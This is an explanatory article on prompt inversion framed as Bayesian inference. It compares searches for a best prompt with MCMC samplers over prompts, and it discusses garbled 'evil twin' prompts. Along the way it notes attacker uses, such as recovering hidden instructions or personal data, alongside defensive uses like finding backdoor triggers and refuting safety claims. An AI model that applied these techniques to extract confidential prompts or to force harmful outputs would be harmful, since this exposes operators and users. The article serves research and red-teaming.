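# Prompt inversion as Bayesian inference: sampling the prompts that could have produced a given output

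## Inverting a language model with Bayes' rule

A language model is a program that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The text it starts from is the prompt, and the text it adds is the completion. Prompt inversion takes a known completion and works backwards to the prompts that could have led the model to write it.

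An attacker may try to recover a prompt to get a company's hidden instructions or a user's personal details, while a developer may do so to find a secret trigger planted in a model or to check a claim that the model wrote something harmful (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025, *GPT, But Backwards*). *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that make a model misbehave.

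### Why the model runs in one direction

Write x for a prompt and y for the target completion, the given text whose possible prompts one is looking for. The target model is the language model under inversion. It scores y after x one token at a time, and the product of the scores is the probability of the whole completion:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The network computes each factor directly. At every position, it produces one number (a logit) for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, *BayesPrompt*, 2026). Suppose x is "The quick brown fox jumps" and y is "over the lazy dog". If the four words of y get probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97 (invented figures), p(y|x) is their product, about 0.81. Checking a candidate prompt is easy because one pass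 of the network over the prompt and completion together yields all four probabilities.

Finding the candidate prompt is the hard part. Calculating how likely a text is to follow a given beginning takes little compute, because it only requires multiplying next-token probabilities. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* that almost any other question about the same probabilities is intractable. One of their examples is "reverse generation", which means finding the missing beginning of a text from its ending.

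Sampling a ten-token prompt for y from left to right requires drawing the first token in proportion to the total probability of all the prompts that begin with it and then lead to y. The model's ordinary next-token probabilities do not give that total, since they take no account of y. The total is hard to compute because it sums over every way of filling the nine remaining places, and each candidate first token needs its own sum. A chat model asked to guess the prompt may well give sensible guesses, but nothing makes the frequency of a guess match the probability that the guessed prompt produced y.

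### The actual prompt and a possible prompt

Inversion can mean recovering the prompt that someone used to produce a text, or finding prompts that could have produced it, whether or not anyone used them. These two tasks are easy to confuse.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the actual prompt. They note that if a model outputs "Bogota", the prompt may have asked for the capital of Colombia. A question about Colombia's largest city could have produced the same output, and this ambiguity makes the actual prompt hard to recover. They trained one inverter, a model that predicts the prompt, on text written by Llama-2 7B Chat, and another on its next-token probabilities. The probability inverter recovered 23.4% of prompts exactly, and the text inverter recovered none. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*,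 Nazir and Morris (2025) used the probabilities from several steps of generation and in one case raised exact recovery from 17% to 60%.

Skapars and colleagues found the same gap with a search method that needs no trained inverter. Their prompts were random strings of one to ten tokens, and their main target was a very small model, TinyStories-33M. The search recovered 79.5% of the prompts exactly when given the full set of logits for a single output token, but only 3.6% when given 25 tokens of plain text. With even shorter prompts, exact recovery from text alone rose from 0.7% with one output token to 16.5% with fifty, but only to 16.7% with a hundred. The same search with full logits recovered over 94% of those prompts, so a weak search is probably not the main reason recovery from text is poor. The text carries too little information to single out one prompt, or at least too little to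 guide a search towards it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the network computes internally at each position. Their algorithm recovers the prompt from those vectors one token at a time, and it made no mistakes on 100 GPT-2 Small prompts of 20 tokens each. Inversion from hidden states therefore has a single correct answer, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) identifies computing it efficiently as the remaining difficulty. The theorem does not extend to output text, because two prompts with different hidden states can still produce the same words.

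*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent figure for exact recovery from text, using an inverse model trained to predict text from right to left. From a single response by Qwen3-0.6B Chat, the model recovered 64.77% of a hundred held-out prompts exactly. The rate fell to 17% when the same kind of inverse model, built on Qwen, was applied to responses from Llama-2 7B Chat. Even 17% is higher than the 3.6% above, and the prompts were much longer, at about 25 to 30 tokens. The tests behind these two figures differ in method and target model, so the gap should be interpreted with caution. One notable difference is that *PTP* used prompts people had written to a chatbot, and its inverse model had been exposed to 400 others from the same collection. It could therefore use patterns in what people tend to ask, which would not help with random tokens.

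When the task is to find a possible prompt, one tests a candidate by feeding it to the target model and checking the output, so a prompt can pass without sharing a word with the original. Li and colleagues state the task as a search for the x that maximises p(y|x). They give two quite different valid answers for "over the lazy dog": the beginning of the fox sentence, and the instruction "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog". Suhail and colleagues define the goal as finding any prompt whose response comes within some tolerance of y.

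### Bayes' rule for prompts

If many prompts can lead to y, the natural question is how probable each of them is. Bayes' rule answers it:

p(x|y) = p(x) × p(y|x) / p(y)

The prior p(x) is the probability of the prompt before y is observed. It usually comes from a language model, which scores the prompt token by token, as it would a completion. The likelihood p(y|x), the product described above, is the probability that the target model produces y after x. The posterior p(x|y) is the probability of the prompt once y is known. When one model supplies both the prior and the likelihood, and reads the prompt and completion as continuous text, the numerator of Bayes' rule is the probability of the prompt followed by the completion. Hu and colleagues describe reverse generation this way.

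That leaves the denominator. The normalising constant p(y) is the overall probability of seeing y from a prompt drawn at random from the prior:

p(y) = Σ p(x′) × p(y|x′), summed over every possible prompt x′

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token prompts. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would need about 10³⁸ seconds, and that covers only one prompt length. Averaging the likelihoods of a manageable number of prompts drawn from the prior does not solve the problem, because for all but very short completions nearly all prompts would have a likelihood close to zero, and the sample would probably miss the few that matter. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) describes the same problem for sentences. It uses a language model as the prior over sentences and a second model as the likelihood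 that a sentence has a wanted grammatical structure, and it calls both computing the normalizing constant and exact sampling generally intractable.

Comparing two prompts is another matter. Divide the posterior of x by the posterior of a rival x′, and p(y) cancels:

p(x|y) / p(x′|y) = [p(x) × p(y|x)] / [p(x′) × p(y|x′)]

A language model can compute every term on the right, so we can tell that x is four times as probable as x′ without knowing how probable either is. Nando Tezoh and colleagues rely on this in their sampler, which uses the prior times the likelihood to decide whether to move from one prompt to another and does not need p(y).

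The meaning of the posterior depends on the prior. If the prior matches the prompts that people really send, p(x|y) is the probability that x was the actual prompt. If the prior is just a language model's probability distribution over text, p(x|y) ranks possible prompts by how natural and how effective they are, and is much weaker evidence of what somebody typed. Skapars and colleagues added a fluency penalty to their search, which amounts to a lightly weighted prior. Exact recovery rose from 95.7% to 98.1% on prompts that resembled the target model's training text, and fell from 79.5% to 75.3% on random tokens. The differences are small, since the search used logits and a prior adds little information to those, but they are in the expected directions.

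### Three things to ask for

Given the prior and likelihood, one can choose a prompt in three ways. The maximum-likelihood prompt is the x with the highest p(y|x), whatever its prior. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) prompt is the x with the highest p(x) × p(y|x). A posterior sample is a prompt x drawn at random with probability p(x|y).

A toy example with invented numbers shows how much these can differ. Suppose the target completion is "Paris" and only three prompts exist.

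| Prompt | Prior | Likelihood of "Paris" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.3000 | 0.77 |
| Which city is the Louvre in? | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.0780 | 0.20 |
| A garbled string of tokens | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.02 |

With only three prompts, the sum is easy to compute. p(y) is 0.3875, and dividing each product by it gives the last column. The maximum-likelihood prompt is the garbled string, because the model answers it with "Paris" 95% of the time and maximum likelihood ignores the prior. The MAP prompt is the question about the capital. A hundred posterior samples would contain that question about 77 times, the Louvre question about 20 times and the garbled string two or three times. Neither search would return the Louvre question, although it accounts for about one in five "Paris" outputs.

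The garbled string stands for what researchers call a pseudoprompt, a string that nobody would write but that makes y likely. Real searches do find such strings. For the garbled string to have a higher posterior than the capital question, its prior would have to be more than about 0.53 (0.50/0.95) times the question's, but in the table it is only a sixtieth as large.

### Energy, fluency and perplexity

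Products of hundreds of small probabilities are awkward to handle, so most of the literature works with logarithms and turns the sign round. The energy of a prompt is

U(x) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

and the posterior is proportional to exp(−U(x)). Low energy means high probability. The word comes from physics, where a system spends most of its time in states of low energy. Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, use this energy to look for good instructions, with one likelihood term for each example of the task that the instruction should explain; with a single completion and no separate input, their formula becomes the one above. Without its prior term, the energy is what a maximum-likelihood search minimises. With both terms, its lowest point is the MAP prompt.

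In the "Paris" example, with natural logarithms, the capital question has an energy of 1.20, the Louvre question 2.55 and the garbled string 4.66. The unknown constant cancels when we subtract energies, just as it did in ratios. The Louvre question's energy is 1.35 higher than the capital question's, so the capital question is exp(1.35), or about 3.8, times as probable. Compared with the capital question, the garbled string's higher likelihood lowers its energy by 0.64, but its lower prior raises it by 4.09.

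The prior term on its own measures fluency, meaning how probable a prompt is as a piece of text. Writers often report it as perplexity, which averages over the n tokens of the prompt:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/n) × log p(x))

If every token of a ten-token prompt has a probability of 0.1, the prompt has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a perplexity of 10, as though each token had been drawn from ten equally likely ones. Low perplexity means fluent text. A twenty-token prompt with the same per-token probability also has a perplexity of 10, but its probability is 10⁻²⁰. The prior, unlike perplexity, isn't normalized for length, so a search for the MAP prompt favors short prompts. A sampler favors them less, because long prompts are individually less probable but far more numerous.

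Both prompts and completions have a perplexity. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues describe methods as minimising the perplexity of an answer, they mean that the methods raise p(y|x), which they also call confidence. A pseudoprompt has a very high perplexity itself but gives the answer a low one.

### Search, sample afresh, or train a sampler

The work discussed below takes three competing views of the problem. One is that inversion is a search for the best prompt, with disagreement over what to minimise and how. Skapars and colleagues take this view. Zhou and Ou ultimately do too, because although they build a sampler for the posterior, they return the lowest-energy prompt it found as an estimate of the MAP prompt.

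Others sample from the posterior separately for each target completion. Nando Tezoh and colleagues start a new random walk through the space of prompts for each completion and keep the prompt where the walk ends. If the walk is long enough, that prompt is a posterior sample, and repeating the process gives more samples.

The third view is that most of the computation should be done in advance, by training a model that takes any y and writes prompts for it. Hu and colleagues argue for this partly because running a new random walk for each input may be prohibitively slow. Li and colleagues train their "investigator" models on many target completions at once, with an objective whose optimum is the posterior at one particular setting of the objective's weights. Training such an amortised sampler takes a lot of compute, but afterwards generating each new prompt takes about as much as generating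 any other short text.

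## The best prompt or a typical prompt: the case for each

The choice of algorithm depends on whether the goal is to find an extreme prompt or typical ones. A search returns an extreme prompt (the maximum-likelihood or MAP prompt), while a sampler returns typical prompts, the kind that make up most of the posterior.

### One prompt that works

Suppose a company claims that its model cannot reproduce a certain private address. One prompt that makes the model write the address refutes the claim, whether that prompt is an ordinary question or gibberish. Anyone with access to the model can check the result by running the prompt once.

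Denamganaï and Subr (2026), in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, apply this reasoning to inversion in general. They object to exact recovery as a test because it counts a different prompt as a failure even when that prompt produces the target. They seek the prompt x that minimises d(f(x), y), the distance between the model's output f(x) and the target y, regardless of the prior probability of x.

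Worst-case questions also call for the best prompt rather than a typical one. A model's resistance to attack depends on the most damaging prompt an attacker can find, and attackers do not draw their prompts from the prior. A ten-token prompt with a perplexity of a million has a prior probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, so a posterior sampler would practically never return it, however effective the prompt was, but an attacker could still use it.

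Searches are also easier to judge than samplers. The better search is the one that finds a prompt with a lower score, and one can stop at any time and keep the best prompt so far. Someone who runs a sampler has to argue that the chain has mixed, which can't be shown from a single prompt.

Denamganaï and Subr take this approach with a gradient-based search. A choice between whole tokens has no gradient, so they let each position in the prompt hold a blend of tokens. They keep a score for every vocabulary token at every position, add random noise to the scores and turn them into proportions with a softmax. The model takes the blended token vectors as input and predicts the target, and the gradient of the prediction error shows how to adjust the scores. A temperature controls how close each blend comes to a single token. Their method learns a separate temperature for each position, and an older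 method with a fixed temperature did far worse in their tests.

The researchers tried prompts of 10 and 80 tokens on two small models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM3-3B, with 25 targets of 20 tokens for each model. They built each target by repeatedly picking a token near a chosen rank in the model's own predictions. Rank 1 gives text the model readily produces, and rank 21 gives text it would hardly ever produce. With 80-token prompts and 2,048 rounds of adjustment, the method reproduced the targets perfectly or almost perfectly, depending on the model. With 10-token prompts, it reproduced 24 of the 25 targets exactly on the 3B model but only 2 of 25 on the 135M model, where the outputs matched the targets by about 39% on average. The researchers were surprised that the larger model was easier to invert.

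These ten-token prompts are all far from natural text, with perplexities from 1.7 million to 31 million on the 3B model. Prompts and targets shared well under 20% of their tokens, so the prompts are not disguised instructions to repeat the target.

An exact match here means that the model outputs y when it always picks the most probable next token. This is a weaker condition than a high likelihood. If every token of a 20-token target were the most probable choice, with a probability of 0.5, the target would match exactly but p(y|x) would be about one in a million.

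### Pseudoprompts and evil twins

Most work on garbled prompts uses gradient-guided token search, which replaces tokens one at a time to minimise −log p(y|x). Nando Tezoh and colleagues define a pseudoprompt as a prompt with near-zero fluency that makes the target completion at least as probable as the real question does.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, showed that such strings can imitate a natural prompt's whole range of outputs as well as a single completion. They took 100 prompts from a set of instructions and had the chat model Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to each. For each prompt, they then searched for a new one that made all 100 responses likely. They measured success by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average drop in the log-probability of the original prompt's responses when the new prompt replaces it. A divergence of zero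 means the two prompts are interchangeable.

One of the original prompts was "Name two ways to aerate soil." From the responses, GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which has a divergence of 19.4. The search returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. The garbled prompt is closer in function, probably partly because it keeps "aerate soil" and "ways" and includes "két", Hungarian for "two", which GPT-4's guess leaves out. It is still not a perfect twin, since a divergence of 3.7 means, if the logarithms are natural, that a typical response is about 40 times less probable after the twin than after the original.

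Across the 100 prompts, a search from arbitrary tokens did about as well as GPT-4's guesses. A search that started from GPT-4's guess beat that guess 92% of the time. The twins also worked on models not used in the search, so they were not just exploiting an accident in one network's weights. When Melamed and colleagues gave them to other systems, GPT-4 as judge awarded the top mark to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku.

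In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B, each of which made the model write a chosen continuation exactly. They could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation, but they could almost never delete the last token. That token usually fits naturally with the first word of the continuation, even though most neighbouring pairs of tokens inside the prompt never occur in the model's training text.

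The remaining tokens fell into two kinds. Keywords had few substitutes, and those were related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Fillers had to be present but could be almost anything. On average, a token had about 303 substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, though the median was only 15. Some replacements changed the continuation sensibly. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one garbled prompt, the model described something as the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona.

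Token order also matters, because shuffling a prompt destroyed its effect even when the last token stayed in place. These strings therefore have structure beyond their choice of tokens, though it is not English grammar.

The natural prompts behaved similarly. They averaged 39 tokens, and Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove 61% of those without changing what the model wrote. The continuation depends heavily on the last token and a few keywords, which helps explain why much of a pseudoprompt can be unreadable. A search that scores only the continuation does not favor readable text in the rest of the prompt.

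The evidence is mixed on how much of a twin is filler. In the 2023 study, replacing one token with a marker meaning "unknown" usually did more damage to the twins than to natural prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 replacements at each position and found many harmless ones. Their test is more informative, because a single odd marker may disturb a model even when the token it replaces is filler.

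*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) extended the comparison to 17 open models of up to about 3 billion parameters, plus a small model trained for the study on children's stories, with whole words as tokens. Nouns and punctuation had the most influence in both optimised and natural prompts. Optimised prompts used tokens that were rarer in the training text. A simple classifier using only a few of the model's internal activations could tell optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, but did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from one another.

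So a pseudoprompt relies on cues that also matter in ordinary prompts, but it puts the network into a recognisably unusual state. This is a serious objection to using pseudoprompts to explain why the model wrote y in ordinary use, but not to using them to find out what the model can be made to do.

### Adding a fluency penalty

Nando Tezoh and colleagues attribute the garbled prompts to the objective. They consider minimising −log p(y|x) alone ill-posed, meaning that it does not provide enough information to determine a single answer. Rakotonirina and colleagues' fillers are an example. If one token has 300 harmless substitutes, at least 300 prompts have the same continuation, and the likelihood does not favour the readable ones. Since garbled strings vastly outnumber readable ones, a search will nearly always end at a garbled one.

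A maximum-likelihood prompt exists for any fixed length, because the number of candidates is finite. The problem is well-posed for someone who wants any prompt that works, and ill-posed only for someone who wants a natural prompt, or the actual one, but leaves that requirement out of the search objective.

Searchers can accept the criticism and keep searching. They add a penalty for unnatural prompts and minimise

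−log p(y|x) − γ log p(x)

where γ sets how much fluency counts. At γ = 0, this is the maximum-likelihood search, and at γ = 1, it is the MAP search.

The right weight on the prior, γ, depends on the number of completions. For 100 responses to the same prompt, the posterior has 100 likelihood terms and one prior term. If the objective averages the likelihood terms, as in the 2023 evil-twins study, γ = 1/100 gives the MAP prompt. A larger γ gives a more fluent prompt than the MAP prompt.

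Melamed and colleagues found that the penalty made their twins more readable but less exact. The search without the penalty came closer to the original's behaviour in 70% of comparisons, though the penalised search still beat GPT-4's guess 81% of the time. Some loss of exactness is to be expected, because a search that optimises for both likelihood and the prior cannot do better on likelihood than one that optimises for likelihood alone, if they work properly.

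A good objective does not guarantee a good search. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran penalised token search from random tokens to find a question with the answer "Roger Federer", one result was "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". Readable questions about tennis surely have lower energy than that. The search got stuck, and its failure is no evidence against the MAP prompt itself. (The measured comparison between such searches and a sampler comes later.)

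### When the most probable prompt is a rare one

A MAP search can mislead even when it finds the most probable prompt. Suppose the target completion is "Octopuses have three hearts." A stock prompt such as "Tell me a fun fact" might occasionally produce it, and so might any of 10,000 more specific questions about octopuses, hearts and odd anatomy. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Number of prompts | Prior of each | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood, each | Total | Share of posterior |
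|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prompt | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1% |
| Specific questions | 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 99% |

The MAP prompt is "Tell me a fun fact", which is a hundred times as probable as any single specific question. But the 10,000 specific questions are together a hundred times as probable as the stock prompt, so a sampler would return the stock prompt only about once in 101 draws. Anyone who saw only the MAP prompt would conclude that the sentence probably came from a vague request, even though 99% of the posterior probability is on questions about octopuses. More computing power would not help, because the search has already found the most probable prompt.

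The stock prompt's energy is 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) lower than that of each specific question. A group of equally probable prompts outweighs a single more probable one whenever the logarithm of the group's size exceeds the energy gap. The 10,000 specific questions therefore outweigh the stock prompt, since the logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2. The number of ways to vary a prompt grows very fast with its length.

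In information theory, the typical set is the region where most of the probability lies. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) explains it with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 0.08%. Each sequence with 14 heads is about 161 times less probable, but there are 38,760 of them, and together they have a probability of 19%. Adding the sequences with 13 or 15 heads brings the total above 53%.

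The effect grows stronger as sequences get longer. Nearly all long draws have an average surprise per symbol, −(1/n) log p, close to the entropy of the source, which is the expected surprise per symbol. The classical theorem assumes that symbols are independent, but words in a text are not. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) generalises it to the perplexity of text from language models. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a random draw is almost never the mode, the single most probable text.

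All this applies to long sequences and spread-out distributions, but prompts may be short and the posterior over them concentrated. In the "Paris" example, the MAP prompt held 77% of the posterior and summarized it well. A short factual answer may have one obvious question behind it. The MAP prompt is likely to be unrepresentative when the output is a paragraph of advice, because there is probably no single obvious prompt for it.

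### The same quarrel in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have argued about this choice for years. A translation system gives a distribution over sentences in one language given a sentence in another, which has the same form as p(x|y). Systems usually used beam search, which approximates the most probable sentence by keeping a few promising partial sentences as it goes. More thorough searches gave worse translations. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text generation methods, reports that exact search often returned the empty sentence.

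Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the goal of finding the most probable translation more than the model. They drew 1,000 translations for each test sentence from systems translating between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On text similar to the training data, the distinct translations covered between 16% and 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. On less familiar text in Sinhala and Nepali, they covered less than 1%. Beam search's answer appeared among the 1,000 draws for 5% to 8% of those less familiar sentences. When an empty translation appeared at all, it appeared about once per thousand draws.

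The mode therefore held so little probability that Eikema and Aziz called it "essentially arbitrary". The random draws matched human translations better in length and in most word statistics. Eikema and Aziz connect their result to typicality.

They also reported that a single random draw was a worse translation than beam search's output. On familiar text, it scored 25.9 on average against 29.4, by a measure of similarity to a human translation. Sampling describes a distribution but does not choose an answer, so when they needed one, they drew 30 translations and returned the one most similar, on average, to the others. This rule scored 30.2 on the familiar text, and 28.8 on the less familiar text, where beam search scored 28.6. Applied to prompts for the octopus sentence, it would return a question about octopuses, because the stock prompt resembles almost nothing else in the sample.

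The best defence of the mode comes from Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*. They argue that a bad mode often comes from a trace of contamination in the training data and that one can remove it. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and the training data occasionally contains one of ten bad ones instead. A perfectly trained model will have a bad abstract as its mode unless the contamination rate is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. With only 20 good abstracts, the mode stays good until a third of the data is bad. Having more good abstracts makes the mode easier to corrupt because each one gets less probability.

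Their measurements fit this account. For LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model, the most probable response to 71% of instructions was an empty one. The exceptions were mostly factual questions with a single answer. When the researchers fixed the length of a translation or story, at up to 12 tokens, the most probable text was nearly always fluent if the length was sufficient.

Sampling has its own weakness. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. The most probable story has no mistakes, but a random draw has ten on average, and only about one draw in 38,000 has none.

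A prompt searcher can borrow their remedy and look for the most probable prompt that also meets some condition, such as a minimum length or a mention of octopuses. Many prompt searches already fix the length. A condition like this would rule out "Tell me a fun fact", but only if the searcher knew in advance to exclude that sort of answer. The result would still not be representative, because even the best specific question, though fluent and apt, would hold only about 0.01% of the posterior. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) defends the mode but agrees with Eikema and Aziz that one has to judge a model as a whole distribution.

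More recent evidence also casts doubt on high probability as a mark of quality. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared the probability of language models' answers with their correctness. Across questions in the same dataset, more probable answers were often more accurate, but among repeated answers to the same question, probability was a poor guide to correctness. Inversion resembles the second case because all the candidate prompts belong to one y, though prompts are not answers and the finding may not fully carry over.

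### Variety and relative weight

A search that finds one way to produce y does not show how many others there are. Li and colleagues note that maximising likelihood would reveal only one of the two strategies for "over the lazy dog". A developer who blocks only that strategy may leave the model vulnerable to the other.

Running the search many times from different starting points would probably turn up several prompts. How often each appeared would depend on the starting points and on which local minima of the energy are easy to reach, so the frequencies would have no particular meaning. Frequencies among independent posterior draws estimate posterior probabilities. If 40 out of 200 such draws for a harmful completion are innocent questions, then innocent questions account for about 20% of the posterior, give or take 3 percentage points.

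An explanation such as "somebody asked about octopuses" covers thousands of wordings. Weighing it against "somebody wanted a fun fact" means adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each, which sampling can estimate and a direct comparison of two prompts cannot. Nando Tezoh and colleagues make a related claim that, of the methods they compare, only their sampler can give a probability distribution over questions for a given answer.

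### How each side answers the other

People who favor sampling can argue that learning a model *can* write a given sentence tells us very little. Ten well-chosen tokens can make a 3B model write 24 out of 25 arbitrary targets, including text it would hardly ever produce by itself. A failed search also tells us little. The ten-token search missed 23 of 25 targets on the 135M model, but another prompt might have worked. A search only puts a lower limit on the best achievable score, so it can refute a claim of safety but cannot establish one.

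Advocates of search can reply that a sampler is no better at establishing safety and is worse at refuting it, because it draws prompts the prior favours. Nando Tezoh and colleagues themselves recommend plain token search when the priority is to make the answer highly probable.

Those who prefer search can also object that a sampled prompt may be typical of the language model that supplies the prior but not of what people write. Ahmed and Singh point out that a model can be very accurate on average at each token and still produce long texts whose overall unpredictability is far from that of real language. The worst-case error grows with length, so a short question is safer than a long set of instructions, but the objection applies to any sampler whose prior is a language model. It favours plain likelihood search, which makes no assumption about what people write, but not search with a fluency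 penalty, because a MAP search with the same prior has the same errors.

The two aims are also closer mathematically than the argument suggests. Li and colleagues' objective for string targets, written for one target completion, is the average over prompts drawn from a distribution q of

log p(y|x) + β₂ log p(x) − β₁ log q(x|y)

The last term, which rewards q for spreading its probability over many prompts, is the only difference between sampling and MAP search. When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the best q is the posterior. When β₁ is 0, the last term disappears, and the best q puts all its probability on the one prompt that a search with fluency weight β₂ would look for.

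If the two weights share a value β smaller than 1, the best q is proportional to p(x) × p(y|x)^(1/β). Lowering β makes the likelihood count for more. In the "Paris" example, the garbled string has 2% of the posterior, but at β = 0.1 its share is 91%, so a sampler with that setting would find this pseudoprompt almost at once. However, the shares would no longer estimate how often each prompt is the one that produced "Paris".

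## Sampling by accepting and rejecting token edits

To return typical prompts, a sampler has to draw from the posterior without knowing p(y), which is a sum over every possible prompt. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the sum by taking a random walk. It starts at some prompt, proposes a change, accepts or rejects it according to a fixed rule, and repeats. With the right rule, the share of steps the walk spends at each prompt approaches that prompt's posterior probability.

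### A walk with the right frequencies

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. Here, a state is a whole prompt. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953 and which Hastings generalised in 1970, builds such a chain. From the current prompt x, it draws a candidate x′ from a proposal distribution Q(x′|x) and computes

r = [p(x′) × p(y|x′) × Q(x|x′)] / [p(x) × p(y|x) × Q(x′|x)]

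If r is 1 or more, the chain moves to x′. Otherwise it moves with probability r. After a rejection the chain stays at x, and x counts once more in the tally.

The prior and likelihood terms in r form the ratio of the two posteriors, in which p(y) cancels. The Q terms correct for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. If a move from x to x′ is ten times as likely to be proposed as the reverse move, a chain without the Q terms would visit x′ too often.

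In the "Paris" example, prior times likelihood was 0.3000 for the capital question, 0.0780 for the Louvre question and 0.0095 for the garbled string. If the proposal picks either of the other two prompts with equal probability, the Q terms cancel. The chain then always accepts a proposed move from the Louvre question to the capital question, and accepts the reverse move with probability 0.0780/0.3000, or 0.26. A chain that starts at the garbled string has a 50% chance of being at the capital question after one step, 68% after two and 77% after five, which matches the posterior to the nearest percentage point.

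These frequencies persist because the chain moves between any two prompts equally often in each direction. In a long run, it spends 77.4% of its steps at the capital question and moves to the Louvre question on 13% of those, or about 101 times per thousand steps. It spends 20.1% of its steps at the Louvre question and moves back on half of those, which is also about 101 times per thousand. In general, the rate of moves from x to x′ is the smaller of p(x|y) × Q(x′|x) and p(x′|y) × Q(x|x′). Swapping x and x′ leaves that quantity unchanged, so the rate of moves back is the same, a property called detailed balance.

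The chain must also reach these frequencies from any starting prompt. Siems (2019), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo on Finite State Spaces*, gives a short proof using a second chain that starts with a draw from the posterior and follows the same rule. If N steps are enough to get from any prompt to any other with probability at least ε, the chance that the two chains have never met after n rounds of N steps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Once they have met, the first chain is statistically indistinguishable from the second.

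The proof assumes that the chain can reach every prompt from every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. It gives no useful estimate of the time required, because ε may be astronomically small for prompts. The speed depends largely on the proposal, and *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) says that a good proposal is often hard to choose.

### Editing a question token by token

*CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) applied the algorithm to sentences. At each step, the sampler picks a position and replaces, inserts or deletes a word with equal probability. Earlier samplers that only replaced words could not change a sentence's length. Insertion and deletion also make every sentence reachable, since the chain could in principle delete all the words and insert new ones. One chain used for paraphrasing turned "what movie do you like most" into "which movie do you think is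 the best" in six edits.

Miao and colleagues' replacement step draws a new word at random, weighting each candidate by the probability of the whole resulting sentence. The chain always accepts a word drawn this way, whereas it accepted 8% to 11% of insertions and 3% to 5% of deletions. The sampler has to score the sentence once for every candidate word, so to reduce the computation they first narrowed the candidates with a forward and a backward language model.

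Nando Tezoh and colleagues built a prompt sampler that uses the same three edits, but its proposals are cruder and take less computation. Their target completions are short answers from NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions. They compute both the prior and the likelihood with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that they fine-tuned on the collection's training questions.

The chain starts from a prompt written by a second copy of the model, which Nando Tezoh and colleagues fine-tuned on the same questions and answers with the token order reversed. Given an answer, this reverse model writes a question from its last token to its first. This warm start is fluent, but it may not yet make the answer very probable. In theory the starting point makes no difference in the long run, but Miao and colleagues found that it matters in practice. When they replaced every word of the starting sentence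 at random, the results were still unsatisfactory after 100 epochs of sampling.

At each step, the sampler proposes replacing one or two tokens (probability 0.6), inserting one (0.2) or deleting one (0.2). It picks the position uniformly at random. New tokens come either from the forward model, given the tokens to their left, or from the reverse model, given the tokens to their right and the answer. The main results use the forward model.

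### When the chain accepts an edit

The acceptance ratio simplifies a great deal when the left-context model proposes the new token. Let t be the current token at some position, L the tokens before it and R the tokens after it. The prior of the current prompt is

p(x) = p(L) × p(t|L) × p(R|L, t)

The sampler replaces t with t′ by choosing a replacement, choosing one of the n positions and drawing t′, which has a total probability of 0.6 × (1/n) × p(t′|L). The probability of the opposite edit is 0.6 × (1/n) × p(t|L). Putting these into r gives

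r = [p(L) × p(t′|L) × p(R|L, t′) × p(y|x′) × p(t|L)] / [p(L) × p(t|L) × p(R|L, t) × p(y|x) × p(t′|L)]

The terms p(L), p(t|L) and p(t′|L) each appear above and below the line. Cancelling them leaves

r = [p(y|x′) / p(y|x)] × [p(R|L, t′) / p(R|L, t)]

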